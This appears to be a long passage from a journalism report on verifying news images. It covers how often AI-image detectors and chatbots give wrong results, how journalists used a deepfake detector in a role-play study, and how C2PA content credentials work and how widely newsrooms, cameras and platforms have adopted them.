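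Supporters of scanning everything have a fair reply to the 4% figure: the flagged pictures include 90% of the fakes but make up only about 2% of all the pictures. At one minute each, checking the 2,923 flagged pictures would take about six shifts, while checking every picture would take nearly 300. A newsroom could also ignore flags on pictures it doesn't plan to use. If it published 500 agency pictures a day, it would have about ten flags to check. On most days, though, none of the ten would be fake, and after a month of false alarms a tired editor might start dismissing flags without checking them.

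Counting flags by supplier could be more useful than acting on each one. At the same assumed error rates, 1,000 pictures from one agency would produce about 20 flags if all were genuine and about 108 if 100 were fake. A single flag would not prove that a picture was fake, but five times the usual number would justify a phone call to the agency. The comparison would have to be with other suppliers of war pictures, because pictures from conflict zones often combine several features that can mislead a detector. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of the detection company ZeroGPT, told Blachez and colleagues that these include unusual lighting, high contrast and blur.

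Running every flagged picture through a second detector would help less than it might seem, because different programs tend to fail on the same pictures. If their mistakes were independent, the second program would cut the 2,797 false alarms to about 56 and leave 113 of the 126 fakes, so two thirds of the remaining flags would be right. But Yu and colleagues found that 37% of the fakes in their test got past at least three quarters of the 24 tools. The same heavy compression could also cause two programs to flag the same genuine photograph.

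The illustration's assumption that detectors catch 90% of fakes is also generous. The best tool in Yu and colleagues' test caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6% of genuine photographs. Among 1,000 suspicious pictures, 300 of which were fake, it would flag 180 fakes and about 11 genuine pictures, so 94% of its flags would still be right. But it would miss the other 120 fakes, which would make up about one in seven of the pictures it cleared. An editor could reasonably hold back a doubtful picture because the tool flagged it, but shouldn't treat the lack of a flag as a reason to publish.

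### Asking a chatbot

The best tool in that test was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model not built for forensics. Reporters without a detector usually have a chatbot, but until recently there were good reasons to advise against using it for verification. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked seven chatbots to verify ten photojournalists' pictures of news events. CJR's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers gave the right location, date and photographer. A fact-checker could have found all three fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

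Chatbots were no better at recognising content made with their own companies' tools. AFP (2025) reported in November that Gemini had called a picture of a protest genuine, although it had been made with Gemini. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) showed three chatbots videos from OpenAI's generator Sora without their watermarks. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, the test used 20 videos based on false claims, and the ChatGPT version was probably GPT-5.2.

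Newer models have improved a good deal, at least on still pictures. The eight that Yu and colleagues tested caught an average of 52% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6% of the photographs, better than the classifiers on both counts. They did less well on the difficult images in Deshmukh and colleagues' test. A version of Gemini was again the best chatbot model at avoiding both kinds of error, but it caught 52% of the fakes and was well behind the two leading commercial detectors.

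Chatbots can use facts about the world as well as the pixels to judge an image. The Chinese model Kimi K3 classed a picture of the Hollywood sign burning in a wildfire as fake, citing irregular letters and flames and the fact that the sign had survived. GPT-5.6 accepted the same picture as real because the light and terrain looked right. Outside facts help most with events that are already well documented. In the first hour after a raid or an earthquake, when editors are under the most pressure, there may be no documentation yet for a model to draw on.

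Sometimes the chatbots caught a fake by reading a label. Yu and colleagues compared 126 social media posts with crops showing only the picture. For the 12 posts where cropping removed both a visible sign of AI generation and text about the claim, the chatbots' average catch rate fell by 45 percentage points. It hardly changed for the 35 posts where cropping removed neither. A reporter who uploads a screenshot of the whole post may get a better answer, but it will be based on clues that a hoaxer can easily crop out. The researchers concede that some models may have encountered these images before. GIJN reports that Bellingcat had the same concern in its geolocation test and dropped five holiday photographs it had already published.

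How well a chatbot checks written claims depends on the evidence it has. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study in which models relying on their built-in knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Web search and advanced reasoning were not enough to make them good at fact-checking, but giving them high-quality evidence improved their performance.

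Chatbots did better in a more recent test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", though NPR advised more caution with the AI summaries above some search results. A chatbot can find articles about a well-known propaganda story, but not about a stranger's video from this morning.

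### Detectors for text

The case for detection software is weaker for text, as Wired's experience with the Margaux Blanchard feature suggests. Mike Perkins, a professor at British University Vietnam whose research found text detectors unreliable, told Thompson that no tool will ever recognise AI content 100% of the time.

The InVID-WeVerify extension has a text classifier that grades each sentence on a four-level scale, from highly likely human to highly likely machine-generated. Milner and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which the best version scored 0.94 out of 1 when each class was weighted by its size, but 0.85 when human and machine text were weighted equally, which implies that it did worse on the smaller class. The models people use to write articles have also changed a great deal since then.

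Even a perfect text detector would give editors only part of what they need to know. It might have flagged Jo Tarnawsky's work for Crikey, although she is a real person, and it would pass an article with invented interviews if a human had written it.

### Journalists with a detector at hand

The benefit of a detector also depends on what journalists do with its result. Researchers at the University of Mississippi and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this with a role-playing exercise modelled on Dungeons & Dragons. According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*, 24 American journalists worked through breaking-news stories involving videos that might be fake. They chose how to check each video and could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for journalists.

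Scott Morgan, a radio reporter, was the first journalist to try an early version, and he describes the experience in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. He played a senior editor at a large news organisation. A colleague showed him a post from Elon Musk's real account, with a video attached, announcing that Musk was leaving Tesla. Morgan could phone the company, look up the supposed successor's account or search for other reports, and each choice led to a new situation. At any point he could also press a button to publish the story as real, publish it as fake or publish nothing. As he played, the researcher running the game, Saniat "John" Sohrawardi, told him how fast the post was spreading. In the story, hackers had taken over Musk's account. Morgan held out for a while, then agreed to publish an article about the hack without having reached anyone at Tesla. He was uneasy about having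 guessed right.

Most journalists in the full study did what the trainers in the previous section would recommend. They started with traditional methods, such as calling established sources, and might turn to the detector when they got stuck or ran short of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have serious social or political effects. A few relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression. Sohrawardi told the university that journalists should be able to verify anything from its context without such tools, but "it will just take longer."

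The team later repeated the exercise with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the importance of the story and explicit suspicions about a video influenced how people used the tool. The researchers again saw participants defer to the software, a habit known as automation bias, and favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

The studies are small, and the researchers were testing their own tool. The players also knew they were in a study about fakes. Morgan admits that it was easier to be suspicious in a game where he expected tricks. In an ordinary week, a journalist sees mostly genuine material and might not think to open the detector, which is one reason supporters want it to run automatically on everything that comes in.

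Morgan used DeFake in his other two stories, about videos of Anthony Fauci and a former campaign manager for Joe Biden. It rated both videos as probably fake, and he had already felt that something was off. A flag deserves weight when a journalist already has good grounds for suspicion, for the same reason that 95% of the flags were right in the second calculation, but a hunch is a weaker reason to trust it. Wrongly trusting a low score could do more harm. An editor who badly wants to run a video might get a low score from a detector that misses 40% of fakes and cancel the phone call.

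## The case for signed provenance and how content credentials work

A detector gives an editor an estimate, and the editor still has to decide how far to trust it. Supporters of signed provenance want cameras and newsrooms to attach evidence of where each genuine file came from. Brendan Quinn is the managing director of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. In *C2PA and Media Provenance updates* (2025), he says that "Proving what's real is easier than detecting what's fake".

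Signed provenance depends on the cooperation of honest photographers, who want people to believe their pictures and can let their cameras sign them. This moves the burden of proof from the viewer to the person who produced the picture. Forgers try to evade detectors, so the detectors' developers have to keep up with every new trick. Quinn calls this an arms race, and Wersényi and Koech (2026), in *Content Credentials*, compare it to whack-a-mole. A signature either matches a file or doesn't, and better image generators don't make signatures easier to forge.

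*Media Provenance* (Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues), a paper from the BBC and the industry group Media Cluster Norway, argues that it is very hard to detect fakes as accurately as broadcasters need. It recommends combining signatures with watermarks and other ways of recognising a file.

The idea of signed provenance is older than AI image generators. About fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as false, staff at the human rights organisation WITNESS began building software that could show a video was genuine. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that they wanted every camera to have this ability and discussed it with Apple in about 2016, but that it was too early for the talks to produce results. In September 2026 Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro with a feature that signs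 a photograph's pixel data when it is taken.

Most of the news industry's work on signed provenance uses the open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to IPTC (2026), the coalition's steering committee includes the BBC, Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The parts of a record

A content credential starts with a hash, a string of characters calculated from the file. Even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different hash, which is why archivists of war footage use hashes to detect later edits. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the technical specification, allows three methods of calculating the hash. With one of them, SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible results, so nobody can realistically alter a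 photograph and end up with the original hash.

A forger can alter a picture and calculate a new hash to match, so a hash alone isn't enough. C2PA prevents this substitution by putting the hash in a signed record.

The record contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model or the location. According to C2PA (2025), a plain-language explanation by the coalition's technical group, there are 20 standard types, and every normal record must have two of them. One contains the hash of the file, and the other lists actions such as "created" or "edited".

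A claim lists the assertions with a hash of each one. If someone changes the date in an assertion, that assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the claim.

The camera or program then signs the claim. It has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone can have. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from the claim, and other people's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the claim. A forger who rewrites the claim can't produce a matching signature without the private key.

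The forger could still make a new pair of keys and sign the altered picture with those. To rule this out, the record includes a certificate that identifies the public key's owner. Companies known as certificate authorities issue these certificates, and web browsers use the same technology to check that a site really belongs to a bank. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. It also runs a conformance programme, in which manufacturers must show that their cameras or software follow the standard and protect their keys.

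The official trust list only recently replaced an interim one, which C2PA froze in January 2026, according to the timetable Quinn presented. Pictures signed with an older certificate while it was in force remain valid under the old rules. This matters to picture desks because, as IPTC points out, the Leica and Nikon cameras on sale in mid-2026 used older versions of the standard.

Certificates expire, so the signing software can get a time-stamp from an independent service, which shows that the signature existed at a particular moment. Years later, anyone can still confirm that the certificate was valid at that moment. A photographer with no internet connection can add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired.

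### One photograph from camera to page

Suppose a photographer in a bombed city has a camera that supports C2PA. When she photographs smoke above a street, the camera calculates the image's hash and records its own model and GPS position in assertions. It adds a thumbnail, lists everything in a claim, signs the claim and embeds the whole record in the image file.

She then crops out some empty road in an editing program. This changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. When she exports the picture, the program checks the camera's record and keeps it in the file with the result of the check. It also adds a second record, which names the original photograph as the parent, lists the crop as an action and contains a hash of the cropped picture. The program signs this record with its own key. C2PA recommends making a new record only at significant moments such as an export, because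 signing takes some effort and fewer records are easier to check.

The software that checks content credentials is called a validator. It compares the picture only with the hash in the newest record, because it can't work out the original's hash after a crop has removed pixels. It therefore relies on the editing program to have recorded the crop correctly, which is one reason for vetting products. An editor can do a rougher check by looking at the camera's thumbnail, which normally remains in the older record and shows what the photographer cut.

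If Brian Walski had combined his two frames from Basra in software that supports content credentials, the record should have listed both as ingredients, and a picture editor could have asked why there were two.

The newspaper's website software makes several sizes of the picture and has to sign each one, because each has its own hash. Since January 2024, the main C2PA record has identified only the device or program that signed it, so the newspaper adds its name in an additional assertion, which it signs with its own certificate.

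The newspaper may delete the earlier records before it does this, because the GPS position could help someone find the photographer or the people in the picture. The standard lets publishers remove individual assertions, but not all software supports this yet. IPTC therefore recommends "clean slate stamping", in which a publisher removes every existing record and adds a new one containing only what it is willing to vouch for. Readers then can't trace the picture back to the camera and have to trust that the newspaper checked it. Paul Reinitz, a consultant who used to work at Getty Images, says in IPTC's guide that "you can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity."

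What a validator reports afterwards depends on what has happened to the file since the last signature.

| What happened | What the validator reports | What an editor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The hashes and signature match, and the signer is trusted | The signer signed this exact picture |
| Someone changed one pixel | The file's hash doesn't match | This is not the file that the signer signed |
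| Someone changed the date in the record | An assertion's hash doesn't match the claim | Someone has altered the record |
| Someone altered the picture and signed it with a home-made certificate | The signer is untrusted | No recognised authority vouches for the signer |
| The record is stored online and the server is down | The record is inaccessible | The check has to wait |
| Someone removed the record | There is nothing to check | Very little |

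A failed hash doesn't show how much has changed or why. Changing one pixel produces the same error as adding a fake explosion, and so does harmless resizing by a social media platform. According to the specification, a failure may also mean that the validator found the wrong record for the picture.

A missing record is even harder to interpret. IPTC hopes it will one day be a sign that a picture might not be trustworthy. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, point out that systems built on the standard can already trust a picture less for lacking one. That would be a poor rule for a picture desk in 2026, because Wersényi and Koech found only a few devices and applications that support the standard. An editor who followed it would have rejected most eyewitness material, including nearly all the footage that investigators used to establish what happened at the school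 in Minab.

### Recovering a lost record

Files often lose their provenance records on the way to a newsroom, usually because a website or platform removes the records. C2PA therefore allows "durable credentials". The signer keeps a copy of the record in an online database, and validators can find it from the picture itself.

One way to find an image's record is with an invisible watermark containing an identification number. The watermark in a durable credential only identifies the record to look up, and a photograph from an ordinary camera can have one. Google's SynthID mark, which OpenAI has said it will also adopt, is itself evidence that someone used AI. The other way is to calculate what C2PA calls a fingerprint and search the database for the closest match. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint describes what the picture looks like, so it changes very little when someone resizes or compresses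 the file.

Both methods can survive a screenshot or a crop, but both can produce errors. A fingerprint search might return the record of a similar picture, so C2PA recommends that a person look at the result. IPTC suggests keeping a thumbnail in the database for comparison.

An altered picture could create a more serious problem. If someone thickened the smoke in the photograph from the bombed city, as Adnan Hajj did in Beirut, the watermark might survive and lead an editor to the record of the original. The editor would then have a genuine record for an altered picture. The specification therefore forbids software to use a watermark or fingerprint in place of the hash. An editor can use a recovered record to find out where a picture probably came from, but someone still has to compare the picture with the thumbnail or get the original file.

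Watermarks also give limited protection against deliberate removal. Adobe has published the design of its TrustMark system, so anyone can study it, and IPTC considers it suitable only for preventing accidental loss. Secret designs make removal harder, but a newsroom that uses one depends on a commercial supplier and its database.

### The list of verified publishers

Anyone can put "BBC News" in a caption, so IPTC keeps a Verified News Publishers List that lets software check whether the BBC really signed a file. A publisher applies with details of its company and news output. If IPTC approves it, the publisher buys a certificate, which costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year. When IPTC (2024) announced the list, publishers signed the main C2PA record themselves. Now approved software signs the main record, and publishers use their certificates for the extra identity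 assertion.

IPTC checks that an applicant publishes news but does not judge the quality of that news. IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* names the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, AFP and WDR among the publishers involved. WDR was also among the German outlets that used material from SalamPix. If WDR had signed one of those pictures, a validator would have correctly reported that WDR had published it.

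### What a valid credential proves

The reasoning from a valid credential to a conclusion about a picture has three steps.

1. The file's hash matches the one in the record, so nobody has changed the file since the signature.
2. The signature matches the claim, so whoever held the private key signed this record.
3. The certificate leads to an authority on the trust list, so the key belongs to the product named in it.

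Together these show which product signed the file and that the file has not changed since. An identity assertion can also show which publisher vouches for it.

The conclusion is only as reliable as each step behind it. A signer may leave parts of a file, such as some ordinary metadata, out of the hash, although the validator reports this. Someone who stole a private key could sign anything with it, and the certificate authority can revoke the certificate only after somebody notices the theft. These weaknesses are probably manageable, since banks and online shops have relied on the same cryptography for decades.

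But an editor wants to know whether the picture shows what the caption says. That depends on several more claims being true, and the credential can't establish any of them.

A camera's signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. The camera signs whatever its sensor records, so it would sign a photograph of a good screen displaying an AI-generated picture. It would also have signed photographs of the toys and religious texts that critics accused photographers in Lebanon of arranging in the rubble.

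Content credentials also don't establish that a caption is true. C2PA separates assertions that the signer vouches for from those gathered from elsewhere, and puts anything a person typed in the second group. The signer might vouch for a camera's GPS position, which could have helped show that a video of French armoured vehicles labelled as Odesa was filmed in Poland. But it couldn't have shown whose vehicles they were. The signer vouches for the position only if it is included in the first group of assertions. Coordinates in a file's ordinary metadata don't qualify, even when the hash covers them.

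The editor also has to assume that the signer is honest. A propagandist can also buy a camera that signs its images. In October 2026, the British government announced a trial of credentials on its own material, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. These could help an editor expose a forged government handout, but not judge whether a real one is misleading.

A picture with a valid credential may still be AI-generated. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to images made with their AI tools, and the record may be what reveals the use of AI. An editor who sees the standard's "cr" symbol but doesn't open the record could mistake a properly labelled fake for a verified picture.

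C2PA acknowledges these limits and says that credentials don't judge whether the information in them is true. CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from a workshop held by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and NYU Journalism, likewise tells newsrooms not to treat tools as a definitive test of what is real or fake. Quinn's slogan is therefore true in a narrow sense. It is easier to prove that a file is the one somebody signed than to detect a fake, but no easier to prove that what the file shows is real.

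### Credentials on the way in and on the way out

News organisations can use credentials to sign what they publish or to check what they receive. Only checks on incoming material can stop a newsroom from being fooled.

Much of the industry's effort so far has gone into signing. Quinn's slides describe the problem as publishers "constantly fighting against being misrepresented", for example when somebody puts a broadcaster's logo on an invented report. France Télévisions signs the video of its daily news broadcast, so anyone with a validator can tell whether a clip has changed since the broadcaster released it.

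Bevan and colleagues describe a BBC trial using eyewitness material. Most of it came from phones that can't sign anything, so journalists at BBC Verify checked it by hand. A plug-in in their existing software then turned their notes into assertions and signed them together with the picture, with almost no extra work for the journalists. Readers could open the record under the picture to see what the BBC had checked.

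In this arrangement, the signature comes after verification and depends on it. If the journalists had mistaken a fake for a real picture, the BBC would have signed the fake and their reasons for believing it. Signing may still make staff check more carefully, since they know readers will see the checks, but the paper doesn't test this. Signing an article doesn't verify its content either. C2PA added support for plain text in the 2026 specification, but a signature on the Margaux Blanchard feature would only have confirmed what readers already knew, that Wired published it.

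A signature on outgoing news can still help the next newsroom. If AFP signs its pictures, a client can confirm that a picture credited to AFP came from AFP and that nobody has retouched it since. This would expose pictures falsely credited to AFP, but it would not have caught the SalamPix pictures, which did come from the agencies named in the credit.

To catch those, an editor would have needed a record that began in a camera. When an unfamiliar supplier sends war photographs, a picture desk could ask for such a record and telephone if there isn't one. With the Princess of Wales photograph, for example, a signature from Kensington Palace would have confirmed only that the palace had sent the picture, which the agencies already knew. A record from the camera followed by one from the editing program might have shown them the alterations before they distributed it.

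Clean slate stamping makes such a check harder, because when an agency removes the camera's record to protect a photographer, its clients can't see that record either. The agency could examine the full record itself, as Reinitz suggests, and then sign the picture under its own name. Its clients would still be relying on its word, but they could require it to say what it had checked.

Camera records would also make detectors more useful by leaving fewer genuine pictures for them to flag by mistake. Suppose again that 140 of the 140,000 pictures a newsroom receives each day are fake, and that none of the fakes has a valid camera record. If 30% of the pictures had one, staff could set those 42,000 aside and run the detector on the other 98,000. At the same error rates as before, about 6% of its flags would be right instead of 4%. If 90% had one, staff would need to scan only 14,000 pictures,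 and about 31% of the flags would be right.

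## Whether content credentials survive publication and get used

The share of published news pictures with a content credential is far below 30%. IPTC's monthly survey, *Metawatch* (2026), examines the main image in up to 20 recent articles from each publisher. In the run of 1 November 2026, it found credentials on 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 sites, or about 40 pictures. If the same share of a newsroom's 140,000 daily pictures had a valid camera record, staff could set about 750 aside and avoid roughly 15 of the 2,797 false alarms.

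Even this is generous, because few of the credentials in the survey are likely to come from cameras. In the July run, 15 of 6,845 images on news sites had a credential, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). OpenAI, whose credentials mark synthetic pictures, had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No newsroom had signed any.

The survey covers published pictures, which the publisher's software has already processed, so a picture desk may see more credentials in the files an agency sends directly. The survey also leaves out video, the focus of the best-known signing project.

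Even basic metadata rarely survives publication. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports that 89.3% of the images in the September run had no embedded metadata, not even a photographer's name. A 2018 study by Imatag, which sampled sites differently, put the figure at 80%. USA Today improved from keeping credit lines on none of its images in 2019 to keeping them on 95% in 2026, while The Washington Post fell from 31% to none. Across four runs in 2026, nine publishers started keeping some metadata and eighteen stopped.

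### Who signs news

France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening bulletins every day since September 2025, and IPTC calls it the first news provider in the world to sign its daily output routinely. It signs each bulletin as one finished video file, so no record has to survive the editing.

A Japanese broadcaster revealed at a Tokyo summit in October 2026 that it had been using the standard in production for a year (IPTC, 2026). Kodera (2026) reports in ITmedia NEWS that Japanese television can't carry the credentials in its broadcast signal.

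Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has introduced a test version of content credentials for photographs on its website and plans to add audio and video. A grant from BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, helped pay for two cameras that sign pictures and for subscriptions to services that transfer and process the files. SSL.com supplied the certificates for free.

The BBC helped create the standard but was still testing it in March 2025, when one of its engineers, Charlie Halford, spoke to a trade journalist. *Content Credentials breaks through but can it achieve industrial scale?* (Pennington, 2025) reported that no broadcaster had yet adopted it for news. At IPTC's Toronto summit in April 2026, the BBC's research department was still presenting a case study.

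The Associated Press joined the BBC and others in a 2025 project that built a prototype tool for signing video at publication. Reuters has worked with Sony on a system that keeps the provenance record from filming to distribution in near-live news, but Sony (2026) describes this as a demonstration at a trade show.

### A photograph's route through CBC

CBC/Radio-Canada, Canada's public broadcaster, has put the first few pictures with its own signature on its website. *Building Trust in the AI Era* (Armstrong, 2025) lists what went wrong at each stage. Armstrong is the broadcaster's content provenance specialist and wants the standard to succeed, so his list of problems is more convincing.

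CBC tested cameras that sign pictures, but other programs had trouble recognising the cameras' certificates. After CBC signed a picture again, the camera manufacturer's own checking service no longer worked with it. CBC also tried a phone app that signs pictures, but the content credentials could disappear when staff downloaded the picture from CBC's library.

Files then pass through that library, known as a digital asset management system. Afterward, their credentials frequently lost information or failed verification. CBC built a tool that lets staff check and sign pictures as they arrive, which is particularly useful for unsigned material from agencies and freelancers. CBC also tried another company's tool, which omitted the creation date and any disclosure of AI edits, and had problems with overwriting earlier records.

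An editor then opens the picture in Photoshop or Lightroom. These programs can record the edits, but they sign with Adobe's certificate because CBC can't assign its own. In some tests, the verification page described changes made with Firefly, Adobe's image generator, only as "Other edits", so a picture editor checking for AI would have missed its use.

Finally, CBC's publishing system sends the picture to a content delivery network, a group of servers that store copies near readers and resize them for different screens. These networks tend to erase metadata when they resize an image, so CBC's first signed pictures come with a link in the caption or article to a verification page. In Armstrong's example, the page loads a signed copy from a separate server. A reader who saves the picture from the article may get a file without content credentials.

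Small losses at each stage add up. If pictures passed through five stages and each stage kept the record for 90% of them, only 59% would still have it at the end. Kaptur (2026) reports from the Toronto summit that most news organisations can't yet keep the record intact from camera to viewer. But CBC and the European Broadcasting Union demonstrated a complete chain for video there, using a Sony camera, Adobe's editing software, a purpose-built signing tool and the Union's player.

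More than 20 media organisations contributed to a common plan for this work, also presented in Toronto. It recommends that organisations sign content at publication, because each editing step would otherwise overwrite the signature. It also recommends that staff verify eyewitness material by hand before adding it to the trusted library, much as BBC Verify did before signing such pictures in its trial.

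Newsrooms also remove some records deliberately, to protect the people who filmed the material. Halford told Pennington that deciding which locations to withhold takes editorial work on each item. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker gives her name and email address while installing editing software that supports C2PA. She later wants to anonymously send investigative reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing, but the record in the file might identify her. A newsroom that received such footage would have good reason to remove the record.

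### What social platforms did with labelled files

In October 2025, Washington Post journalists made a video with Sora, confirmed that its credential identified it as AI-generated, and posted it on eight social platforms. Their article *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to see.

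ZDF's Sora clip of a mother and her children came from the internet. If staff got it from one of these platforms, the clip had probably already lost its credential, leaving only the visible watermark, which they missed.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no others.

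Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved since October. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models (IPTC, 2026).

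Platforms can't read a content credential that the generator never added. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add credentials to pictures from its own AI site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Six months later, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, included a Meta image in its test files. According to the study's file list, the image had an ordinary metadata tag marking it as AI-generated but no content credential.

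Indicator counted labels that users could see, but a platform can show a label without keeping the signed record. LinkedIn displays the "cr" symbol on pictures with valid credentials, but IPTC found that the displayed copy no longer has the record, so a journalist who saves that copy can't check the signature. The symbol alone is weak evidence because, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns, anyone can paste it onto a picture.

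### Cameras

Leica released the first consumer camera with content credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). By July 2026 IPTC also listed professional models from Nikon, Canon and Sony, a Sony camcorder and Google's Pixel phones. Halford told Pennington that phones matter more than professional cameras because newsrooms receive far more material from the public.

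Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones add a content credential only to pictures edited with AI. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* calls this misguided, since an untouched photograph gets no proof that it is genuine. PetaPixel asked every camera manufacturer why progress was slow. Many were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it.

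Sony says its still cameras can also record depth information, which shows whether the lens was pointed at a three-dimensional scene or a flat picture of one. This partly answers the objection that a camera would sign a photograph of a screen.

Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, then suspended the service because of a flaw in the signing. *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (2026), a guide by the software company SoftwareSeni, says that Nikon revoked all the certificates and had not restored the service by early 2026. The system is designed to handle such flaws through revocation, which warns editors not to rely on the signatures. But honest photographers who had bought the camera also lost the feature.

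Changes to the standard also cause problems. According to IPTC, Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum told the Toronto summit that products built on early versions no longer work with recent validators. IPTC advises newsrooms on the standard, yet in November 2026 its survey found credentials on four images from IPTC's own website and classed all four as invalid. The results page, IPTC (2026), gives no specific cause. An editor using the same software would have seen a warning about these genuine pictures.

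### What adoption costs

A publisher's certificate is a small part of the cost, and IPTC expects newsrooms to spend most of the money on integrating the signing software into their existing systems. Tami Hoffman of ITN, the British news producer, told Pennington that the expense of buying new hardware and changing a whole newsroom's workflow was "holding a lot of newsrooms back".

Halford said that making every editing step compatible would be expensive for the BBC while so few products supported the standard. Some of the BBC's software is its own, so no supplier will update it. He hoped that most editing products would eventually include the feature at no extra charge, and some suppliers have begun to add it. blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) reports that Fotoware, a Norwegian company that sells asset management systems, added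 full support in September. CBC was already planning to replace its library and publishing systems and wanted the new ones to handle credentials automatically. A small newsroom without such plans would have to pay for the change separately, and a picture desk might get more protection by spending the same money on another editor.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in the summer of 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. The accompanying code of practice recommends combining signed metadata with a watermark, according to IPTC. Masnick reports that the rules led Anthropic to watermark the text its models generate.

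News publishers have a different duty under the Act. They must put a visible label on AI content that falls under its rules, according to *Drupal and C2PA*, a web developer's guide (Pagano, 2026). They may also add a signature as further evidence.

California also has rules for AI companies, which were due to start in the summer of 2026. The same law requires large platforms to make any information about whether content is AI-generated "conspicuously available". The Washington Post expected this requirement to start in 2026, but the law gives platforms until January 2027.

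In December 2026 neither law required anyone to sign a genuine photograph. Both should make it easier to recognise pictures from AI companies that comply, but they do little to help a picture desk confirm that an unsigned photograph is real.

### The reply that the gaps will close

Supporters of credentials say these are the problems of a young system. No broadcaster was using the standard for news when Pennington spoke to Halford, but about a year and a half later at least two were using it routinely. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). It has labelled more than three billion videos as AI-generated, according to the marketing company Make Influence, though it used a mix of credentials, watermarks and users' own declarations.

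Most of the technical faults also have known fixes. Publishers can set most delivery networks to keep metadata, and USA Today, a large publisher, has repaired its system and kept it working. Brendan Quinn told Indicator that the platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. Angela Pacienza, executive editor of The Globe and Mail, told the Toronto summit that "Big tech is not going to help us".

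The share of images with credentials in IPTC's survey rose from 0.09% in May 2026 to 0.54% in November. It would be rash to project the same sixfold growth every six months, which would take the share past 19% within another year. The rise is based on a few dozen pictures, the early runs covered fewer publishers, and the growth may come from news sites using more AI-generated illustrations. Counting only images signed by a camera or a news organisation would measure progress better.

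Wider use of content credentials would also help some newsrooms sooner than others. An agency that gives its photographers cameras that support credentials could be getting signed pictures from most of them within a few years. Newsrooms that rely on eyewitness video would wait longer, because people who film an explosion will use whatever phone they have, and many will send the clip through an app that removes the credentials.

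### Has a credential stopped a fake?

The clearest example of a credential affecting a newsroom's decisions involves genuine photographs. In November 2026 The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. The newspaper's email warned that some features use AI in ways a photographer might not notice, and that the finished picture's metadata could identify it as AI-generated. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) reports that the newspaper did not say which features it meant. Adobe says the law requires its programs to add these labels automatically when someone uses certain generative tools, and that users can't turn them off. The labels may still help the Times if they discourage photographers from altering news pictures with AI.

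No newsroom seems to have reported stopping a fake because its content credential was missing, failed a check or identified it as AI-generated. Checkers used Google's SynthID watermark to expose several of the fakes described earlier, but the published accounts of those cases don't credit content credentials.

Some successes may have gone unreported, because a picture editor who opens a record, sees that an AI tool made the picture and deletes the file has no particular reason to tell anyone. But broadcasters have publicised their signing projects and the awards they won, and catching a fake this way would be much better publicity.

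## The case that speed and cost cause the errors

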